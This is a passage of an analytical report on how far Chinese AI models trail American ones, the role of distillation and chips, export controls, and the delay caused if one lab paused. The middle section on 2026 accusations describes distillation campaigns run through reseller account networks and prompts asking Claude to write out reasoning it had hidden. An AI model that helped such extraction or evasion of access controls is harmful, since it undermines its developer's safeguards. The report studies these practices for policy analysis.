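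When Raschka wrote on December 3, Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. But Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 52 days after Fable 5.1's release and published the weights after 64 days, so the 93-day figure overstates how long Moonshot took to match Fable 5.1. It correctly measures how far back one must go from December 3 to find an American model as good as the best Chinese one.

Of the releases Raschka lists, K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag when its weights were published, at 64 days. K3 was 95 days behind, R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175. So American developers of open-weight models are about three months behind Moonshot.

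All these lags are low estimates, because Raschka counts from the first closed model that was at least as good. Fable 5, which scored below K3.1 Pro, came out 136 days before it, on June 9, so the true lag at release was between 1.7 and 4.5 months. It was probably not near the top of that range if other American models with scores closer to 337 came out in between. The lag could also be longer if unreleased models are counted. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1. If so, that model was at least 99 days old when K3.1 Pro came out.

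By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. That lead is more than twice the gap between K3.1 Pro's score, which it had reached by October, and that of Fable 5, which was released in June and scored at least 323.

### How the forecasts did

scaling01 had forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on December 23, and a Chinese lab on the national trend on March 7, 2027. Both forecasts now look too slow. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 was within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. If the two indexes agree, Moonshot reached that level on October 23, two months before the central forecast and two weeks before the earliest date in its 90% interval.

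The two indexes may not agree, because Kimi models do better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch's. If Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27 as planned, K3 was 84 days (2.8 months) behind on the Progress Index when it first came out. By the same rule, counting from the next stronger model, it was 4.4 months behind on the ECI. Adding the 1.6-month difference to K3.1 Pro's 1.7-month lag gives 3.3 months, which would put K3.1 Pro level with the American frontier of mid-July. Fable 5 was already out by then, so the conclusion still holds after this correction, but only by a small margin.

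It also applies only to overall scores. When Artificial Analysis ran a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro scored 37%, while Fable 5.1, the model it had supposedly matched overall, scored 60%.

If K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview, the forward-looking gap was 6.5 months measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or 7.9 months measured from its first use inside Anthropic. Moonshot would then have caught up with Mythos Preview a little over three months after releasing K3, instead of the forecast five.

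Forecasts that the gap would close did no better. Dborin predicted in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, based on how quickly the lag on the Artificial Analysis index was shrinking. On that day, the best open model was 93 days behind. scaling01 had also noted that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on that index in February 2027 if the July trends held. This forecast cannot be tested on its original terms because of the change of index, but a 12-point gap in late October does not suggest that Moonshot was about to do so.

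All of these forecasts extrapolate from the pace that Moonshot and other Chinese labs set while American labs kept releasing stronger models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that for anyone considering a slowdown, the important question is how large the gap would be if the American labs slowed down. K3.1 Pro's quick arrival is good evidence that Moonshot can follow Anthropic a few months behind, but much weaker evidence of how fast Moonshot would move with nobody ahead of it.

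### The warning of a nine-month lag

On November 27, Tom's Hardware ran a headline warning that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". In the article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) attributes the risk to export controls, the state of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. The headline is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the lag of two to four months measured for K3.1 Pro.

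The story probably came from reporting the day before. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

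Delays like these could easily produce a nine-month lag. Between Chinese releases, the backward-looking gap grows by one day every day, because the American model that the best Chinese one matched keeps getting older. K3.1 Pro matched a model from September 1, so the gap on the Progress Index will reach nine months on June 1, 2027, if no Chinese lab releases anything better by then. If that remains true until Moonshot's next major model, and that model comes a full year after K3.1 Pro, the gap will be almost fourteen months just before its release.

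## How much Chinese progress depends on American work and chips

Moonshot's models trailed Anthropic's by a few months while Anthropic kept releasing stronger ones. If the American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have no newer American models to copy or learn from and might slow down.

Suppose the leaders stop when the follower is seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on the ECI, so the follower would have about 8.2 points to make up.

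- A follower whose progress is entirely its own keeps gaining 14 points a year and closes the gap in seven months.
- A follower that draws half its speed from the leaders drops to 7 points a year and takes about fourteen months.

More generally, if a share *d* of the follower's speed comes from the leaders, closing the gap takes 7 ÷ (1 − *d*) months. That is a little over nine months if *d* is a quarter and 28 months if *d* is three quarters.

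The formula assumes that the follower loses all this help on the day the leaders stop. But a lab could stop developing new models and keep selling its existing ones. Followers could keep learning from those, so even a dependent follower might catch up in about seven months and slow down only afterwards.

Measuring *d* is hard because the leaders have never stopped for long. The evidence is indirect, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns distillation.

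### How distillation works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the parameters to make text written by people more probable. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the text. If the teacher answers a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the developer trains the student to reduce

loss = −[ln p(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …]

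where p is the student's own probability for each token. A token that the student thought 10% likely adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it thought 90% likely adds only 0.1. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the tokens it didn't choose, which carry more information. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text.

A lab can also use the teacher without copying its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes labs asking Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It adds that a lab may have the teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student trained on these grades and tasks still has to find its own solutions, so it could in principle become better than its teacher, which a student that only imitates answers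 mostly can't do.

DeepSeek reported a test of imitation when it published R1. Its researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the 800,000 samples they had prepared for R1, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. For a model of that size, imitation worked better and took less compute. But the fine-tuned model still trailed R1, which scored 79.8%, and the experiment doesn't show how much a very large model would gain from a teacher only slightly better than itself.

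Distillation can transfer only what appears in the teacher model's output, which is one reason American labs usually hide their models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. That reasoning may be useful for training even if Claude reached the answer differently. A developer also needs a strong base model and the chips to train it, which distillation doesn't provide.

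### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the labs got access through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

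Anthropic later wrote to two senators, in June, accusing Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September it published a longer report accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some of them had fed Claude their own users' conversations or secretly passed customers' requests on to it.

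| Lab | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude | Compared with R1's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | 4 times |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | 16 times |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 36 times |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 189 times |

The two counts for Alibaba may overlap. The last column is only a rough guide to how useful the traffic was, because one exchange may be a small step in a longer task, and labs probably discard much of what they collect. Still, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than enough exchanges for serious fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look few compared with the data it generated with its own models.

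Anthropic attributed the February traffic using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

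Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, but it didn't publish the underlying records with the announcement, so readers have to take its word on who sent the requests. It also competes with these labs and used the announcement to argue for export controls. Even if the attributions are right, Anthropic could see only what the labs asked and what Claude answered, not how much of that went into a finished model.

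The three labs did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). China's Commerce Ministry responded in July, after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The ministry rejected the accusation and called distillation a common practice in both countries (translation published with CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). By September, it was saying that the American charges had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026).

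Even if Kratsios' accusation is true, Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training, unless Moonshot had earlier access. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, and Moonshot must have started training K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, well before Fable 5's release.

Anthropic responded to the campaigns by building systems to detect them and by tightening checks on accounts for schools, security researchers and startups. The government was slower to act. In April, Kratsios warned of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)), but export controls still didn't cover the practice in late June (Osmonbekov in Fortune (2026)). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which bars companies from receiving American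 technology without a license (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The restrictions the government imposed in November were on chips.

### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress, but neither he nor Anthropic gave a figure for how much it contributed.

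The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to a measurement. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the model missed its planned November release partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective (The Business Times). Z.ai then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but new restrictions on computing power threatened to delay it further. GLM-5.2 had come out in June, so the safeguards may have helped stretch the interval between releases from five months to about six. That would make Z.ai about a sixth slower, and a lab with *d* at one sixth would close a seven-month gap in 8.4 months.

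This is a very crude estimate, from one anonymous source and one lab. The safeguards were not the only cause of the delay, which biases the estimate upward, but they probably didn't stop all distillation, which biases it downward. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, built on an older and smaller model, so it hadn't stopped making progress.

K3 did far worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, although it had nearly caught up with them on some general indexes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those answers would contain little about them. The government testers had switched off such safeguards on the American models, so they could see abilities that a developer training on the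 models' answers could not easily reach.

The hypothesis is plausible, but other evidence fits it less well. K3 was also weak on very hard mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a similar weakness in cybersecurity, though DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. Moonshot may instead have worked less on these subjects. A better test would be to check whether K3 is also unusually weak in other subjects that Claude's filters block, such as the riskier parts of biology.

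### Papers, people and open-weight models

Distillation gets most of the attention because it breaks the American companies' rules, but Chinese developers also learn legally from published American research. Every model in this report is based on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 models with a version of Muon, a training method that American researchers published in 2024. Leading American labs now publish much less about their best models, so Chinese developers probably learn less this way than they used to. If the labs stopped publishing altogether, Chinese developers could still use the earlier work.

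Followers also learn from seeing that something works. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for improving its models, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order, the lab needs 5.5 months on average to find the right one. A follower that knows which idea worked needs one month. A follower that knows only that one of the ten worked still needs 5.5 months on average, but it can commit money and staff knowing that the effort can succeed. DeepSeek was closer to the second follower's position when it released R1 four months after o1-preview, because OpenAI had shown the model's results but hidden its reasoning. If the leaders stopped, followers would have to find the next such idea without knowing that it existed.

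Researchers who move from the United States to China bring knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If American labs stopped training models, more of their researchers might join Chinese labs to continue their work.

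American open-weight models probably matter less to Chinese progress than they once did. Meta's Llama models were once the best that anyone could download, and developers everywhere built on them. By late 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind Moonshot's, so the strongest Chinese labs had little to gain from it.

### What American developers take from Chinese labs

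Ideas also travel from China to the United States. DeepSeek has published both its method for compressing attention memory and FlashMLA, the code that runs it efficiently. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists FlashMLA among several DeepSeek tools that anyone can use. Moonshot's K3 stores information in the same compressed form. Outside China, FlashMLA is included in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models that began at the University of California, Berkeley. The French company Mistral gave its Large 3 model an architecture much like that of DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their designs, so it is unknown whether they use the method.

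Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek to consult its young engineers about a bottleneck in moving data, and that they suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips. iFeng's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) retells the story and places it around the release of V3. The story is second-hand, but it fits the fact that much of V3's efficiency came from careful handling of data transfers.

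DW reported that China's Commerce Ministry went further, claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is quite possible, and in R1's case it would be legal, because DeepSeek's license explicitly allows it. American labs therefore owe some of their speed to Chinese work, though they would lose less than Chinese labs if the exchange ended, because their models are stronger.

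### Computing power

Chinese labs also depend on American chips, and this dependence is easier to measure. Researchers compare different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of computing.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used this unit for Epoch AI's study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From that they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips probably filled the buildings:

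- The three buildings in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
- A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100.
- The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. The interval for Horinger's capacity alone puts that share between 3% and 12%.

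One site doesn't represent a whole country, but the national figures are not much better for China. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 60% of the computing power at Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

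China is short of chips, and especially of the fast memory that goes into them, but not of data-center buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put Chinese data-center capacity at over 24 gigawatts at the end of 2026, against 56 in the United States. Smuggled memory would be of limited help, because Huawei's chips are also falling further behind. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times as much memory as Huawei can get at home in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

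Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough to run strong models. DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial customer traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, the model typically began to answer in 0.28 seconds and wrote about 138 tokens a second (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). DeepSeek chose the sample, and most of the input was text the system had already processed and stored, which makes a fast start much easier.

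Training a large model is harder than running one, since thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Huawei pretrained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its own 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). A Huawei-led team also further trained DeepSeek's largest model on at least 1,000 of the newer 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least a few more years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

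### Export controls at the end of 2026

American policy on chips has moved in two directions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, directly to China. It now reviews license applications for these chips case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming it will refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

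Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 capacity is larger than that of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. According to DW, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and probably used them in Thailand.

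The US government has been closing this route. In guidance dated May 31, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China or with parent companies there. A rule that took effect on November 19 added license requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centers.

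Days later, the department put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One is an Alibaba subsidiary and the others belong to the Megaspeed group, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert chips, but did not say they had done so (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)).

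It is too early to see the effect of these rules in benchmark scores. But Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign computing power would at least double the time between its major releases. If that is right, and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed or less and need at least fourteen months to close a seven-month gap, even if it owed nothing to American research.

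If the American labs stopped training, that wouldn't cause that loss, and it might leave more chips for Chinese labs. The American labs would need fewer chips, and the companies that sell and rent out chips would look for other customers. How many of those chips Chinese labs could use would depend on whether the export controls held.

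## Calculating the delay if one lab left the field

If one American lab stopped, the gap with China would matter much less, because the lab's closest rivals are other American labs. The delay would depend on how much the remaining labs had relied on that lab and how much of its work they would have done anyway. Researchers can estimate the delay from the lab's lead, its share of the field's research, or what happened in other fields that lost a leading contributor.

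Suppose a lab accounts for a quarter of the field's research input, meaning the staff, computing power and AI assistance that go into improving AI. It is two months ahead of the next lab. When advanced AI is three years away, the lab stops all research for a year and then resumes at its old size and speed.

### The lead over the next lab

The leader would have reached advanced AI in month 36 if it hadn't stopped. Instead, the second lab gets there first, in month 38, a delay of two months. If the leader had stopped for only one month, it would still have arrived first, one month late. The delay is the length of the stop or the lead, whichever is shorter, so a two-month lead limits the delay to two months even if the leader never returns.

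This method assumes that rivals don't learn from the leader. If a quarter of the second lab's speed comes from the leader's results, it makes nine months of progress during the year and arrives in month 41. The delay is then five months, even though the leader was only two months ahead.

### A production function for research

Economists often treat research as production, with staff and equipment as inputs and ideas as the output. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by doing the same things twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this doesn't work in research, because a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless.

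Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model of growth that can allow for such duplicated effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its usual form, the central equation is

progress per year = constant × R^λ × A^φ

- R is the field's research input.
- A is the level already reached. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given capability.
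- λ (lambda) sets how much extra input speeds up progress. Doubling the input doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.
- φ (phi) sets whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder.

The delay doesn't depend on φ. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time shows that reaching any given level takes a fixed total of R^λ, whatever φ is.

With λ at 0.5, if a lab that supplies a quarter of the field's input leaves for a year, the field makes 0.75^0.5 = 0.866 of a year's progress in that time. The missing 0.134 takes 49 days to make up once the lab is back. If the lab leaves for good, progress that would have taken three years takes 3 ÷ 0.866 = 3.46 years, a delay of 5.6 months.

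| λ | Progress in the year of the stop | Delay from a one-year stop | Delay from a permanent exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 years | 20 days | 2.1 months |
| 0.4 | 0.89 years | 40 days | 4.4 months |
| 0.5 | 0.87 years | 49 days | 5.6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.81 years | 71 days | 8.7 months |
| 1 | 0.75 years | 91 days | 12 months |

For the one-year stop, the production function gives a delay of 49 days, which happens to be close to the two months calculated from the lead. The calculation from the lead treats each lab as working alone, while the production function treats the whole field as sharing one pool of knowledge. The results therefore differ more for a permanent exit, where the lead still gives two months but the production function gives almost six.

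### Estimates of λ

Published values of λ cover most of the range in the table. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many studies and found an average of around 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labor. Earlier results listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software in one calculation and 0.14 in another.

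The older studies mostly used patents or national data, which may be a poor guide to a few large AI labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of equation for AI labs, with R combining labor and computing power, but says only that λ is at most 1. According to Trammell, hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be divided among many workers.

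A λ of 0.2 may be too low for AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers. With λ at 0.2, a field with a tenth of its input would keep 63% of its speed, which is not a dramatic slowdown. With λ at 0.5, it would keep 32%.

Secrecy probably pushes λ down. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy describes a natural experiment in American patents. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, but later began publishing them after 18 months. The number of new applications that infringed on pending ones then fell by 5–15%, which suggests that some inventors had been repeating work they couldn't see. Leading AI labs publish little about their best models, so they may also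 repeat much of each other's work, which would reduce how much the field loses when one of them stops.

### Returns to research are a different number

Researchers have published more estimates for AI of a related quantity, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

If r is above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with large uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues use about 1, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds 0.825 for computer chess, the software field with the best data.

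These figures can't be used in place of λ, because different values of λ can give the same r. An r of 1.25 could come from a λ of 0.4 with 1 − φ at 0.32, as in *GATE*, or from a λ of 1 with 1 − φ at 0.8. Our lab's one-year stop causes a delay of 40 days in the first case and 91 days in the second.

Estimates of r are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input, and assume that both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would raise r to 2.1. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that this method probably overstates the returns a good deal, at least for chess.

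### A field that keeps growing

The calculations so far hold the field's research input constant, apart from the stop. If the input triples every year instead, a year's research now is small compared with a year's research just before advanced AI arrives, so the field can make up for the loss quickly. With λ at 0.5, a one-year stop now delays advanced AI by only 12 days instead of 49. If the lab stops in the last of the three years, the delay is 37 days. A lab that wants to delay advanced AI by stopping for a fixed period therefore achieves a longer delay by stopping late, though it has to know roughly when advanced AI will arrive.

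Growth also shortens the delay from a permanent exit, from 5.6 months to 2.6. The delay can't exceed 3.1 months, whatever λ is. A field that triples its input every year grows by a third in that time, so the remaining labs are never further behind the input that the whole field would have had.

Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power, and this growth need not slow when one lab leaves. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. On those figures, better algorithms account for about 42% of progress on a logarithmic scale. The 49 days of lost research in the constant-input case would therefore delay advanced AI by only about 21 days if the rivals' training runs kept growing at the same rate.

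### How large a share one lab has

Computing power is the only part of research input for which there are comparable public estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American labs at the end of 2025. The delays below are for a one-year stop with constant input, and treat each lab's share of the five-lab total as its share of the field's research:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Delay if λ = 0.5 | Delay if λ = 1 |
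|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 56 days | 104 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 51 days | 94 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 37 days | 71 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 31 days | 59 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 19 days | 37 days |

A quarter is thus a realistic share for one of the largest labs, but probably on the high side, because the total leaves out smaller American labs and all Chinese labs, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) doesn't yet cover. The estimates are also rough. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so its share of the five labs' total could be from 18% to 36% even if the other four estimates are right.

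They also include the chips that serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. A lab that spends an unusually large part of its computing power on customers does a smaller share of the research than the table shows. A lab can also contribute more ideas than expected from the number of chips it has. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips, and researchers everywhere used its method.

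### Replacement and rivalry

If rivals take over half of the idle lab's staff, chips and funding, the field loses 12.5% of its input instead of 25%. With λ at 0.5, the field makes 0.875^0.5 = 0.935 of a year's progress, and the delay falls from 49 days to about 24.

If a lab gave up its chips, others would probably take them quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and supply was tight in the spring of 2026, when rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

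The departing lab's chips wouldn't necessarily go to its closest rivals, though. The five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Recommendation systems, image generators and smaller developers use much of the rest. If a lab with a quarter of the five-lab total released all its chips, and the remaining users split them in proportion to what they already had, the other four labs would get about a third. With a third of the input replaced, the delay is 33 days. The leading labs have been expanding faster than the rest of the industry, so they would probably get more than their proportional share.

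A temporary stop should lead to less replacement than a permanent one. A lab that plans to return in a year has good reason to keep its staff and chip contracts, and it can continue selling its existing models. In the pause Irving proposes, for example, the lab moves its researchers to safety work and products, so rivals would gain few of them.

Losing a rival, by contrast, lengthens the delay, because a strong competitor spurs other labs to spend more. If the other labs invested 10% less without it, their input would fall from 75% to 67.5% of the field's old total, the field would make 0.675^0.5 = 0.82 of a year's progress, and the delay would rise from 49 days to about 65. If they also absorbed half of the departing lab's input, the total would be 80% and the delay would be 39 days.

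The 10% is only an illustration. It is hard to measure how much a lab spurs its rivals, because their spending also responds to customers, investors and advances in the technology. The effect could also take longer than a year to fade, since labs sign contracts for chips and data centers well in advance. (Whether particular labs sped up the field in the past is a separate dispute.)

### Simultaneous discovery

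If several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, losing one of them should delay it only slightly. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently around the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal case in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single author only because others gave up when they learned that someone had beaten them.

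Such a list shows that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy reviews studies that try to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit almost all the protein structures they determine in one database, often before publication, so a study of that field could count nearly all of them. It found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins.

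If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published it after twenty years. At 10% a year, which Clancy suggests as a possible figure for important ideas, that chance falls to 12%. Important problems attract more people. For example, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in ideas when people can see their importance in advance, and much less when the importance becomes clear only later.

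Advanced AI is clearly an idea of the first sort, since several very rich companies are trying to build it. This supports the view that it would arrive without any one of them, but gives little indication of when. Even if rivals had a 10% chance each year of making the missing discovery, the typical wait would be more than six years. For the average wait to be two months, they would have to make such discoveries at a rate of six a year. That may be realistic for a routine improvement every lab is already testing. It is much less certain for an approach nobody else thinks is promising, and if advanced AI requires one of those, losing the lab that would have found it could cause a far longer delay than the lab's share of research input suggests.

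### When a leading scientist dies

A scientist's unexpected death is closer to the case of a lab that leaves, because it removes one contributor for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent scientists who died early and suddenly. The coauthors' output, measured by the number and quality of their papers, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a coauthor's ideas were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that output fell because the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

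If the same happened to rival labs, the production function would have to include lost productivity as well as lost input. With λ at 0.5, the field would make 0.866 × 0.95 = 0.82 of a year's progress if the rivals became 5% less productive, and 0.80 if they became 8% less productive. The delay would rise from 49 days to between 65 and 74.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died early with similar subfields that had not lost a star. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield. But scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that leading scientists can hold a field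 back by staying in charge too long, because outsiders hesitate to challenge them.

Rival labs resemble the outsiders in this study more than the collaborators. If their combined output rose by 8.6% after the leader stopped, the field would make 0.866 × 1.086 = 0.94 of a year's progress, and the delay would be about 22 days. The delays calculated from the two studies for the same hypothetical lab range from 22 to 74 days.

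Neither result transfers well to AI. In the life sciences, a shortage of resources and the standing of the people who controlled the subfield helped hold outsiders back. An AI lab can outbid its competitors for chips and staff, but it can't block their papers or turn down their grant applications. When a lab stops, others can also use its many chips and thousands of trained people, whereas a scientist's knowledge is partly lost. Both differences make a lab easier to replace than a scientist. The studies also counted articles over years, while the delay in AI is weeks or months.

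### The unknown that matters most

For small shares, the production function reduces to a product:

delay ≈ λ × the lab's share × the part that rivals don't replace × the length of the stop

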